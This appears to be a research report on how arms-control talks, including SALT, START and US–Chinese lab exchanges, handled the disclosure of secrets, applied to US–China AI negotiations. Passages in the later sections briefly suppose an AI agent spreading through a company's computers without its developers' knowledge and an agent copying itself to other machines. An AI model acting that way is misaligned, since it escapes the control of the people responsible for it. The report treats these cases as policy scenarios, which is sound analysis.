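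In the model, a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals only whether the other side is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a government that cheated would do no better than one that armed openly without a deal, so both sides might as well make a deal and save the money they would spend on arms. A deal is also possible without any inspections if each side can see enough with its own satellites and spies.

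### The cases

Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question staff of the office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

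Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking the factories would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its stocks of war material were.

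US–Soviet talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements after satellites had improved each side's view of the other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept this on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles. In the SALT II talks, the two sides disagreed over telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test, which can confirm compliance but also reveal details of the missile.

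These cases show that negotiators worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence of how often it prevents agreements, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge afterwards how severe each side had thought the trade-off was. They note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

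The Iraqi case also conflicts with the model's assumption that each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose. American officials mostly did not realise how dangerous inspections were to Saddam, so they misread his refusals. Officials could make the same mistake about AI. If Beijing refused to let Americans into a data centre, it might be hiding a forbidden model or only protecting military secrets kept in the same building.

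Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, because inspectors must look harder for them. This makes cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement limited to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has better prospects and could work even if the trade-off were not ideal. Its subtitle calls a race to superintelligence "self-defeating". If both governments believed that, they would be less tempted to cheat and could manage with less monitoring.

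The US–China dialogue has not yet produced any limit to verify. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and they warn that reports may let a reader infer what they leave out. Warnings sent through the incident channel would carry this risk. The risk would probably be greater for Beijing, since the trade-off is more severe for states that keep more about themselves secret. During the Cold War, though, American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage.

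### Claims that nobody can check

In the models so far, what the monitoring state learns is true, but in talks it may hear false claims. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the costs. One of his two explanations is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

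Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thought Japan's deliberate secrecy might have contributed to this. Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea of the army's strength.

A government may exaggerate its AI capabilities to deter an attack or get better terms, or play them down to avoid provoking a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete, but the Americans built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret,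 which helped it avoid a race.

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if making it carries no penalty and nobody can check it. If strong and weak governments would both say that their models can break into a power grid, a listener learns nothing from hearing it. Bluffing can also make a question less informative. In the earlier example, the question about the electricity network raised the Chinese analyst's estimate from 20% to about 56%. If officials without such models asked it 40% of the time instead of 10%, to seem more advanced, the estimate would rise only to about 24%.

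Bluffing therefore protects secrets, but it also makes honest warnings less convincing. An American official who had seen a frightening test result and wanted Beijing to take it seriously would face the same doubts as one who had made it up. Fearon notes that cheap talk can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and that the conclusion also changes if states deal with each other often enough to build reputations. A standing dialogue might allow this where a single summit would not.

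Better information would not remove Fearon's other cause of war, commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both causes contribute to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more.

### Two models of a race

Learning each other's true capabilities might calm the two governments, or it might make them race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance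 that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

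| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks. A weak team can win only if the other is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, it chooses a safety level of only 0.4. According to the paper's summary, danger increases with information, but the last row shows that when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

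Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model by adding luck, and applied it to two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. Their variable *m*, *decisiveness*, measures how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. The first state's probability of winning is *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores and *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, which matches the older model's assumption.

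When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close sacrifice safety to win. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so openness can be dangerous even when the leading state is far from certain to win. When *m* is lower, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities, because a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners will not help much.

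Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and higher as the goal comes into view. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American effort became faster and less cautious. For AI, the governments' beliefs about *m* may matter as much as its true value. If both think a few months' lead will decide the contest, they may act as though *m* is high.

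The historical evidence is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had convincingly shown what it had. But American officials knew by 1961 that they were far ahead, yet the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. The space race fits their model better. The Americans learned from Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and they hurried to launch their own satellite.

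Both models cover only disasters that hurt everyone and leave out the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, that a state might use what it learns to attack a rival. The same leak could therefore make an accident less likely and an attack more likely. If Chinese officials learned that American models were far ahead, they might stop cutting corners to catch up, but they would also know more about what they would face in a conflict.

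These models also do not let states choose what to reveal, though Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this as an extension. They treat a rival's capability as entirely known or entirely unknown, while an official's remark in a meeting usually reveals only part of it. *The IAEA Solution* does consider deliberate sharing. In its model, the leader can sometimes prevent a race by giving the laggard other technical discoveries in return for a promise not to pursue one kind of technology. For AI, the two governments would have to choose discoveries that did not help with the dangerous technology itself.

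### Intelligence that a state would like to share

A government may also want to tell a rival something it learned by spying. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about others' violations of international rules but fear exposing their *sources and methods*, the people and techniques used to gather it. They test this argument on historical evidence but do not model it mathematically.

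A draft chapter of their book *Secrets in Global Governance* gives an example from 1978, when American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear programme. They did not publish the evidence, although it could have helped other countries put pressure on Pakistan. The United States did publish its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This won it support, but a CIA memo the next year warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

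Suppose American intelligence sees a Chinese AI agent spreading through a shipping company's computers without its developers' knowledge. Washington would want to warn Beijing, but the warning would show that Americans can see into that network. A vaguer warning would protect the source, but Beijing might not believe it. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little harm if the other side already knows about the method or cannot evade it. Here, the warning would do little harm if the company had already found the American access and was about to close it.

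Their solution is to give the intelligence to an international organisation that can keep it secret and act on it, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This does not fit the US–China incident channel as the governments have described it, because warnings would go to the rival itself. A neutral body could receive warnings instead, but both governments would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, and the history of the inspections in Iraq would make that difficult.

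Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that states also have reason to stay silent because publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it and making the violators look more threatening. A confidential channel would reduce this problem, since one government could warn another without telling everyone else that a rule is failing.

### States as single players

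Coe and Vaynman, Fearon and the race models all treat a state as one player with one set of aims. (*Racing to the Precipice* models teams instead of states, but treats each team the same way.) Fearon says in a footnote that leaders may sometimes benefit from a war while their people suffer the harm, but he leaves such cases aside. The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles show why divisions within a state matter. The Soviet military had resisted inspections for years on security grounds. Soviet political leaders then concluded that the military mainly wanted to hide its waste and incompetence, and they became willing to accept inspections that would embarrass the military without weakening the country.

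These models treat each government as a single player, so they cannot represent an official who reveals more than the government wanted, such as an engineer who describes a test to win over sceptical listeners or a delegate recruited by an intelligence service. They can help a government decide which information to share, but they cannot show how well its delegates will keep the rest secret.

Private companies also hold many AI secrets. An American laboratory might keep an incident from its own government to protect its business, leaving Washington with nothing to tell Beijing. Or it might publish a result that officials would have preferred to keep quiet. To capture either case, a model of a race between two states would have to include the laboratories as players with their own interests.

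The conclusions also depend on payoffs that are hard to estimate. Changing the invented numbers in the training-limit example by a few points could turn an impossible deal into a possible one. The argument that monitoring needs both a lower and an upper limit does not depend on those numbers, but they determine whether any level of monitoring falls between the limits. The race models have a similar weakness, because they assume that both states know *m* and feel the same enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that believes its rival thinks *m* is high might cut corners on safety even if it thinks *m* is low itself.

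## What was revealed and withheld in Soviet–American arms talks

Some Cold War nuclear negotiators knew less about their own country's forces than the other side did, although formal models treat each government as a single player. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. SALT I produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a temporary freeze on missile launchers in 1972. SALT II ran from November 1972 to June 1979. Archives have since opened and several negotiators have compared their recollections in public, so the record is much better than the record of AI talks. However, most of the documents and anecdotes come from the American side.

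According to Tal's *SALT Begins*, the heads of the American and Soviet delegations, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, agreed at the start to keep the meetings classified and give no press briefings. Smith also had to clear his statements with Washington. These rules controlled what reached the newspapers and what Smith could say, but Soviet diplomats might still learn about Soviet weapons by listening to him.

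### Secrets kept from one's own diplomats

At one formal session Semenov, a deputy foreign minister for a decade, got confused about which was larger, the rather small American Minuteman missile or the enormous Soviet SS-9. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues". Allison (1974) told the story in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, an article about John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn*.

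Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later described the same division at a 1994 conference of former officials (transcript in Savranskaya and Welch 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). He said that Soviet negotiators had never volunteered a figure for their own nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one, then accepted it or adjusted it a little. They also used American names for the weapons. Dobrynin said his ministry did not discuss nuclear doctrine and learned what it knew about nuclear war from American sources. He admitted to some exaggeration and was recalling events from many years earlier, but another passage from the conference supports him. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a Soviet participant recalled that friendly officers would tell him what he needed and add, "Please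 don't tell anyone that I told you."

By supplying the figures, the Americans revealed how accurately they could count Soviet weapons. If they said that the Soviet Union had 300 missiles of some type and it really had 320, Soviet officers would learn that 20 had escaped notice and could agree to the lower number. There is no public evidence that they did this. Soviet officers also knew that American satellites photographed their missile fields, so an accurate figure would not have surprised them. In return, the Americans got to negotiate with people who would not otherwise have discussed the subject.

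Ogarkov's request suggests that he also worried about what Soviet civilians would learn, since the Americans plainly already knew about the SS-9. This secrecy left Soviet diplomats with little to leak, but it also made them worse at understanding what they heard. Dobrynin said that when the Americans went into detail, he often could not tell whether they were serious or trying to impress him, and he struggled to report it to Moscow. A diplomat who knew too little to judge a sincere American warning could therefore mistake it for a bluff.

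The same thing could happen in AI talks. If an American described what a Chinese model had done in an American test, Chinese diplomats might hear about it for the first time, in front of a colleague from the laboratory that built it. American diplomats could likewise learn from Beijing something an American company had not told them. In either case, the speaker would reveal how closely their government watched the other country's models, and might embarrass the people whose cooperation the talks needed.

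### A remark about empty silos

In April 1970 Semenov argued for a ban on producing missiles that carry several warheads. He complained that people who thought such missiles improved deterrence treated land-based missiles in known positions as the only weapons that mattered. He said there were also submarines and aircraft, and that early-warning systems might let the land-based missiles launch before an attack arrived.

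To the Americans this sounded like *launch on warning*, a policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Under such a policy, a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973), a declassified history written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, uses the delegation's cables to reconstruct what followed.

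On 12 May Smith asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch on the "possibly fallible" signals of a warning system. Ogarkov advised Semenov to wait until the next meeting to answer, and later complained privately to the senior American officer that a military man should have known the answer without asking. When the officer said he did not know it, Ogarkov claimed that the Soviets had been applying doctrine from American manuals.

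This suggested to the Americans that Moscow might think launch on warning was American policy. If so, it would help explain why Soviet negotiators paid so little attention to American worries about missiles in silos, since those missiles would have been launched before an attack reached them. The American delegation noted that some Soviet uncertainty might help deter an attack, but judged it better to correct the mistake. Semenov said his government had noticed that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told the Senate that some people were suggesting such a policy. Smith replied that the suggestions came from private individuals and members of Congress, and that Laird had called the strategy very dangerous. Smith invited a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and a Soviet delegate later said that Moscow considered the question closed.

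Lambert records no matching Soviet statement, so the United States had disclosed its position on a central question of nuclear strategy without learning the Soviet position in return. It lost little, because Laird had said much the same in Congress. The exchange also corrected a belief that could have made the Soviet Union more likely to fire in a crisis, and the Americans learned which of their own publications Soviet planners read. Smith's question was a legitimate request for clarification, but it was also a way to gather intelligence about Soviet doctrine, and Ogarkov seems to have treated it as intelligence gathering.

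### Messengers outside the delegation

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, without telling senior American security officials that the talks existed, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Dobrynin therefore knew things about American policy that some of the officials responsible for it did not.

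Private envoys could also reveal a leader's intentions. After Jimmy Carter won the 1976 presidential election, the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman travelled between Washington and Carter's home state of Georgia and told the Soviets what he believed Carter intended. According to Savranskaya and Welch, Dobrynin said that Harriman was not Carter's representative, but that Moscow treated him almost as an official channel. Harriman said that Carter did not feel bound by everything in the 1974 Vladivostok agreement, which Carter's predecessor had made with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and that Carter wanted much deeper cuts. When Moscow asked how many missiles, Harriman said two or maybe three hundred. Dobrynin called this "a big revelation".

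When Secretary of State Cyrus Vance brought the proposal to Moscow in March 1977, Soviet leaders had known its outline for about four months and had already debated how to respond. They rejected it. Vance had also briefed Dobrynin in detail shortly before the trip, so part of the disclosure was deliberate. It is hard to say whether Harriman's disclosure did any damage. Dobrynin said Moscow refused because it saw the proposal, together with Carter's criticism of the Soviet human rights record, as an attempt to impose a new agenda. He thought that explaining proposals in advance through unofficial channels usually helped.

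An expert who talks to Chinese officials in a Track II meeting could find herself in Harriman's position if they believe she is close to the White House. She could reveal a real US intention too early, or share her own guess, which they might report to Beijing as US policy.

### Counting weapons in SALT II

SALT II ended with the first agreed exchange of data on the two countries' nuclear forces. A memorandum signed with the treaty in June 1979 listed 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles, and 156 heavy bombers. The American figures were 1,054, 656 and 573. So Dobrynin's statement that the Russians never gave a figure cannot apply to the end of SALT II.

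Each side could already see most of these weapons by satellite, so the exchange disclosed little. It mattered mainly because both governments now counted the same things in the same way and started from the same totals. A treaty that limits numbers needs this agreement, because otherwise each side can accuse the other of cheating when they only disagree about what counts as a bomber.

The totals left out facts that satellites could not show as easily, such as a missile's *throw-weight*, the weight of the payload it can carry. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper critical of the treaty, criticized the lack of agreed data on the launch weight or throw-weight of the Soviet SS-19. According to that paper, the missile reportedly first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence could not estimate its size confidently enough to question the Soviets about it until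 early 1975.

This gap mattered because SALT II limited each side to one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5%. The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their new type and then began testing the SS-25, which they described as a permitted modernisation of the old SS-13. The United States said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

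Outsiders could not easily settle this because errors in the American estimates could have created the apparent difference between the missiles. Suppose the Americans estimated the old missile's throw-weight at 100 units and the new one's at 150. If the first estimate was 20% too low and the second 20% too high, the true figure for both was 125. There is no evidence that American estimates were that bad. But Moscow would not disclose the specifications, so it could not prove its case even if it was telling the truth. President Ronald Reagan's compliance report to Congress called the missile a "probable violation" and said that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous (Reagan Library, 1984).

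### The signals Americans could not name

American estimates of Soviet missiles relied heavily on telemetry, the data a missile transmitted during a test. A missile used about 50 channels, each carrying a measurement such as fuel flow. American listening posts, ships and aircraft intercepted the signals. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were encrypting some channels, and American negotiators wanted them to stop.

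Asking the Soviets to leave particular channels uncoded would have revealed something about American intelligence. If the negotiators had named the fuel-flow channel, Moscow would have learned that the Americans could pick it up and knew what it measured. A complete list would have been worse. If it had named 12 channels out of 50, Soviet engineers could have concluded that the other 38 were either unimportant to the Americans or beyond their reach. They could have moved their most sensitive measurements to those channels without breaking the agreement.

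The three American administrations that negotiated SALT II took this problem so seriously that for several years they forbade their negotiators to say the word "telemetry", according to The Washington Post. The Americans pressed for restrictions on "deliberate concealment measures" instead, until a Soviet negotiator used the word himself. The ban probably protected very little by then. SALT I already prohibited concealment that impeded verification, and the Soviets had stopped encoding data from some tests after the Americans complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance disputes, so Soviet engineers must have known that Americans were reading the data. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reported this complaint in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*.

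The final compromise let each side encrypt telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification" of the treaty. Because it did not list any channels, the Americans did not have to reveal which ones they needed, but the Soviets had no clear rule to follow. Edward Rowny, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, called it a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but then refused to put the provisions he wanted into the treaty. Rowny opposed the agreement, and his account leaves out the American reason for preferring vague language.

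Vance partly got round the problem by referring to a test that had already happened. *Time* reported that in July 1978 the Soviets had used a complex code to hide data from missile warheads during tests in the Pacific. On 23 December Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the "29 July practice" would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) is the only record of the meeting that the State Department's historians found.

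Gromyko learned from this that the coding used on that day prevented the Americans from checking something the treaty would limit, but not which channels mattered or which ones the Americans could still read. The statement covered only the kind of encryption used in July, and Gromyko's silence was a weak form of agreement. The Soviets had just tested another missile with encoded data, the heavy SS-18, while Vance was negotiating. According to the newspaper report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, American officials said the encoding endangered verification.

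The two governments could use a similar method to define an AI incident. They could agree that one side must warn the other about an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, instead of describing what an agent would have to do to require a warning. Both already know about the attack, so neither would have to reveal what its own unreleased agents can do or which intrusions it can detect. They would still have to argue about anything that did not resemble it.

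### How the dispute worsened

The United States never ratified SALT II. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, each side said it would respect the limits if the other did. The Soviets reportedly increased their encryption sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, told The Washington Post he thought this was a response to the American decision not to ratify. The 1984 compliance report found that Soviet encryption violated the treaty's terms. Most arms-control experts challenged the administration's accusations about encryption and other Soviet programmes, according to a Los Angeles Times (1986) opinion article hostile to the administration.

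The clearest evidence that either side used the compliance talks to collect intelligence comes from this period. When the Americans complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, a Soviet commissioner asked them which information they could not pick up. The Americans refused to say, because the answer would have shown the limits of their electronic collectors. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a *Washington Times* article that drew on a secret American report from 1984, describes the exchange.

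The Soviet request could also have been innocent. The treaty banned only encryption that impeded verification, so a Soviet official who wanted to comply would need to know what the Americans were missing, though one who wanted to cheat would ask the same question. The account comes from an administration that was trying to show that the Soviets broke agreements. But even if the Americans had trusted the commissioner, they would have had good reason to refuse, since his superiors would have seen the answer too.

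American intelligence also took part in this process. When a U.S. Senate committee questioned two American members of the commission in a closed hearing in September 1979, Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officials accompanied them. Because the commission dealt with suspicions that intelligence had raised, a complaint could show the Soviets what American agencies had noticed.

Robinson quoted an unnamed American weapons expert who said that the Soviets had been working on a way to avoid interception since discovering how much the United States relied on telemetry. Their missiles would record the data on tape and drop it by parachute in a capsule. If the expert was right, the Soviets were using their knowledge of this reliance to defeat American monitoring. The expert did not say how they had discovered it. They could have learned it from the talks, espionage or the American press. Robinson's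 own article, for example, included an official's remark that the United States had a secret way to measure a missile's accuracy without telemetry.

Two other losses were more clearly harmful, but neither came from the negotiators. The Soviets had obtained the manual for an American reconnaissance satellite, the KH-11. Daniel Graham, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, claimed in Robinson's report that the Soviets had not known until then that the satellite took pictures, though he was campaigning against SALT II and may have exaggerated. The United States also lost its monitoring stations in Iran early in 1979.

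### START I and the exchange of test data

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It settled the telemetry dispute by requiring each country to broadcast all the telemetry it collected during its own missile tests, normally without encryption. The treaty also prohibited jamming, narrow beams that were hard to intercept, and the kind of capsules Robinson had described. It allowed limited exceptions. After a test, the testing country had to give the other side recordings of the broadcasts and information to help interpret them.

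The Americans no longer had to explain which missile test signals they used, because the Soviets had to provide all of them. An American request for a missing recording would reveal only that it was missing. The exchange also hid gaps in American coverage, because the Americans could receive data even from tests their listening posts had missed.

Exchanging recordings of missile tests gave each side information about how the other's missiles performed. Both had reason to accept this because START limited throw-weight directly. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Akhromeyev accepted a common ceiling during the negotiations, set by cutting Soviet throw-weight by about half. Checking that ceiling required better data than counting silos could provide. The treaty allowed some secrecy by letting the country conducting a test decide which measurements to make. It is not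 publicly known whether either side's weapons designers learned anything important from the recordings.

A comparable AI agreement might require each government to hand over the complete results of certain tests, so that neither would have to reveal which results it already had by other means. But the superpowers took more than a decade after the first complaints about encryption to agree on such an exchange, even though they already had a treaty limit that they needed the data to check.

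### A lock worth giving away

Sometimes the American government wanted the Soviet Union to learn something. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks largely because it had weak control over the nuclear weapons it had placed with allied forces in Europe. A collection of public information about the locks by Steven Bellovin of Columbia University includes an account of an inspection in which officials found an allied aircraft ready for take-off with nuclear weapons on board. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 the Kennedy administration began a crash programme to fit locks to weapons in Europe (Executive Office of the President, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

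In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that kept commanders from firing nuclear weapons without permission. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case in which the leading country helped itself by giving technology to its rival, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. The disclosure did not depend on a treaty or on Soviet information in return. How the designs reached the Soviets is less well documented than why the United States shared them, but the disclosure appears to have been at least partly public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks at an arms-control conference in Michigan.

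Bucknall and colleagues write that the first locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. The earliest was a three-digit combination lock, and a later type was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. A Soviet engineer could understand the principle without learning how the American bomb worked. Knowing the principle might help a thief, since American designers realised that someone could wire around the early locks, but the Soviet government had its own bombs and little reason to steal an American one. Moscow might also have inferred from the disclosure that Washington was worried about its control of weapons in Europe, but it could have learned this from the public budget and debate over the locks.

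Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Soviet Union used the information against the United States. The benefit is harder to establish, because the accounts do not show how much American advice contributed to Soviet locks.

Later locks would have been much riskier to share. According to Bellovin's page at Columbia, designers buried them deep inside the weapon and made it disable itself if someone tampered with it or entered too many wrong codes. An engineer could hardly explain such a lock without explaining parts of the bomb, which made China's later request for the same technology more difficult. In a later discussion of unauthorised launches with Soviet officials, the American side proposed covering technical safeguards and procedures without touching on state secrets, according to a record published by the National Security Archive.

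Some AI safety methods are also easier than others to separate from the systems they protect. An American laboratory could explain a rule that an agent must get a person's approver before copying itself to another computer without revealing much about the agent. If the laboratory had instead trained the agent to be less likely to copy itself, explaining the method might require explaining how it trains its models. Simple safeguards would therefore be easier to share early, before developers build them more deeply into their systems.

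### What the talks gained

To illustrate the benefits of SALT I, an American participant recalled in an interview for the broadcaster WGBH an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 12,000 missile-defence sites by 1975. Under the amended treaty, it had 100, so the United States had many fewer defences to overcome if it ever had to retaliate. Nobody can check whether Moscow would have built as many sites as estimated without a treaty. American intelligence had overestimated Soviet missile numbers before, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

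The most useful disclosures concerned misunderstandings, such as the Soviet belief about launch on warning, or gave both sides data they needed to carry out an agreement. The benefit of the talks did not depend on American negotiators learning Soviet secrets in the room, since satellites could see the sites.

### Where the missile analogy fails

A country needed silos, submarines and bombers to deploy its long-range nuclear weapons, and satellites could count most of them. It also had to test new missiles in the open, where the other side could track them and intercept their signals. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which model is running inside or what it can do. A developer can also copy a model without building anything. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on each side's disclosures, which would be harder to check.

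Released AI models are easier to study than missiles because a rival can often use or download them, while neither superpower could borrow the other's missiles to examine them.

Data from AI tests could also be more useful to a rival than data about missiles. An enemy that learns a missile's throw-weight knows how much the missile can carry, but not how to build it. A full record of an AI test might include the testers' elicitation methods and all of the model's responses. A rival could use those responses for *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one to copy its abilities cheaply. An AI version of START I's data exchange could therefore spread the capabilities it was meant to monitor, unless the two sides shared only results.

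Private companies also helped build American missiles, but the government was the customer and controlled the secrets. AI companies hold many of their own secrets, so an American delegation might have to ask a company whether a Chinese statement was plausible, or whether an American model had done something similar. The Soviet Foreign Ministry could at least have asked the generals for information the state already had, but the American delegation might need facts that no part of its government had.

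Missiles also changed slowly enough for negotiators to spend years defining them. SALT II's 5% limit applied to physical measurements that stayed the same after a country deployed a missile. AI developers replace their models much faster, and people may discover new ways to use a model after its release. An agreed list of what each country's models could do would quickly go out of date, so the two governments would have to keep exchanging information, and each exchange could reveal too much.

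## US–Chinese nuclear laboratory exchanges and the espionage inquiry of 1999

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began visiting each other around 1980, soon after their governments established diplomatic relations. In the mid-1990s their laboratories set up a formal programme of exchanges on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The programme collapsed in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The programme is the closest precedent for the AI talks because it involved the same two governments and a technology in which one was well ahead.

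Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the exchanges. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) draws on Hecker's years as director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Prindle wrote *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) while managing China projects at Sandia, another of the three American weapons laboratories. Both believed in the exchanges, so their claims about what the programme achieved need more caution than their descriptions of how it ran.

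### Early visits

In January 1979 Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. When Wang asked what interested him, Agnew said "defense science".

Through the contacts that followed, Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. According to Hecker, no Westerner had visited it before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and brought home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he later said he had told them very little.

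The rock could help Americans work out how powerful Chinese weapons were. Seismologists estimate the size of an underground test from the waves it sends through the ground, using a formula such as *m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* depends on the rock around the explosion and along the waves' path. For illustration, a magnitude of 5.5 means a yield of about 25 kilotons if *a* is 4.45, but 100 kilotons if *a* is 4.0.

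John Hopkins, who led the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur in 1990 with four other people, three of whom were associated with American intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only Hopkins and his wife were full-fledged weapons scientists, and he calls the access they gave the group extraordinary. So years before Congress complained that China used laboratory visits to collect intelligence, the United States was doing much the same in China.

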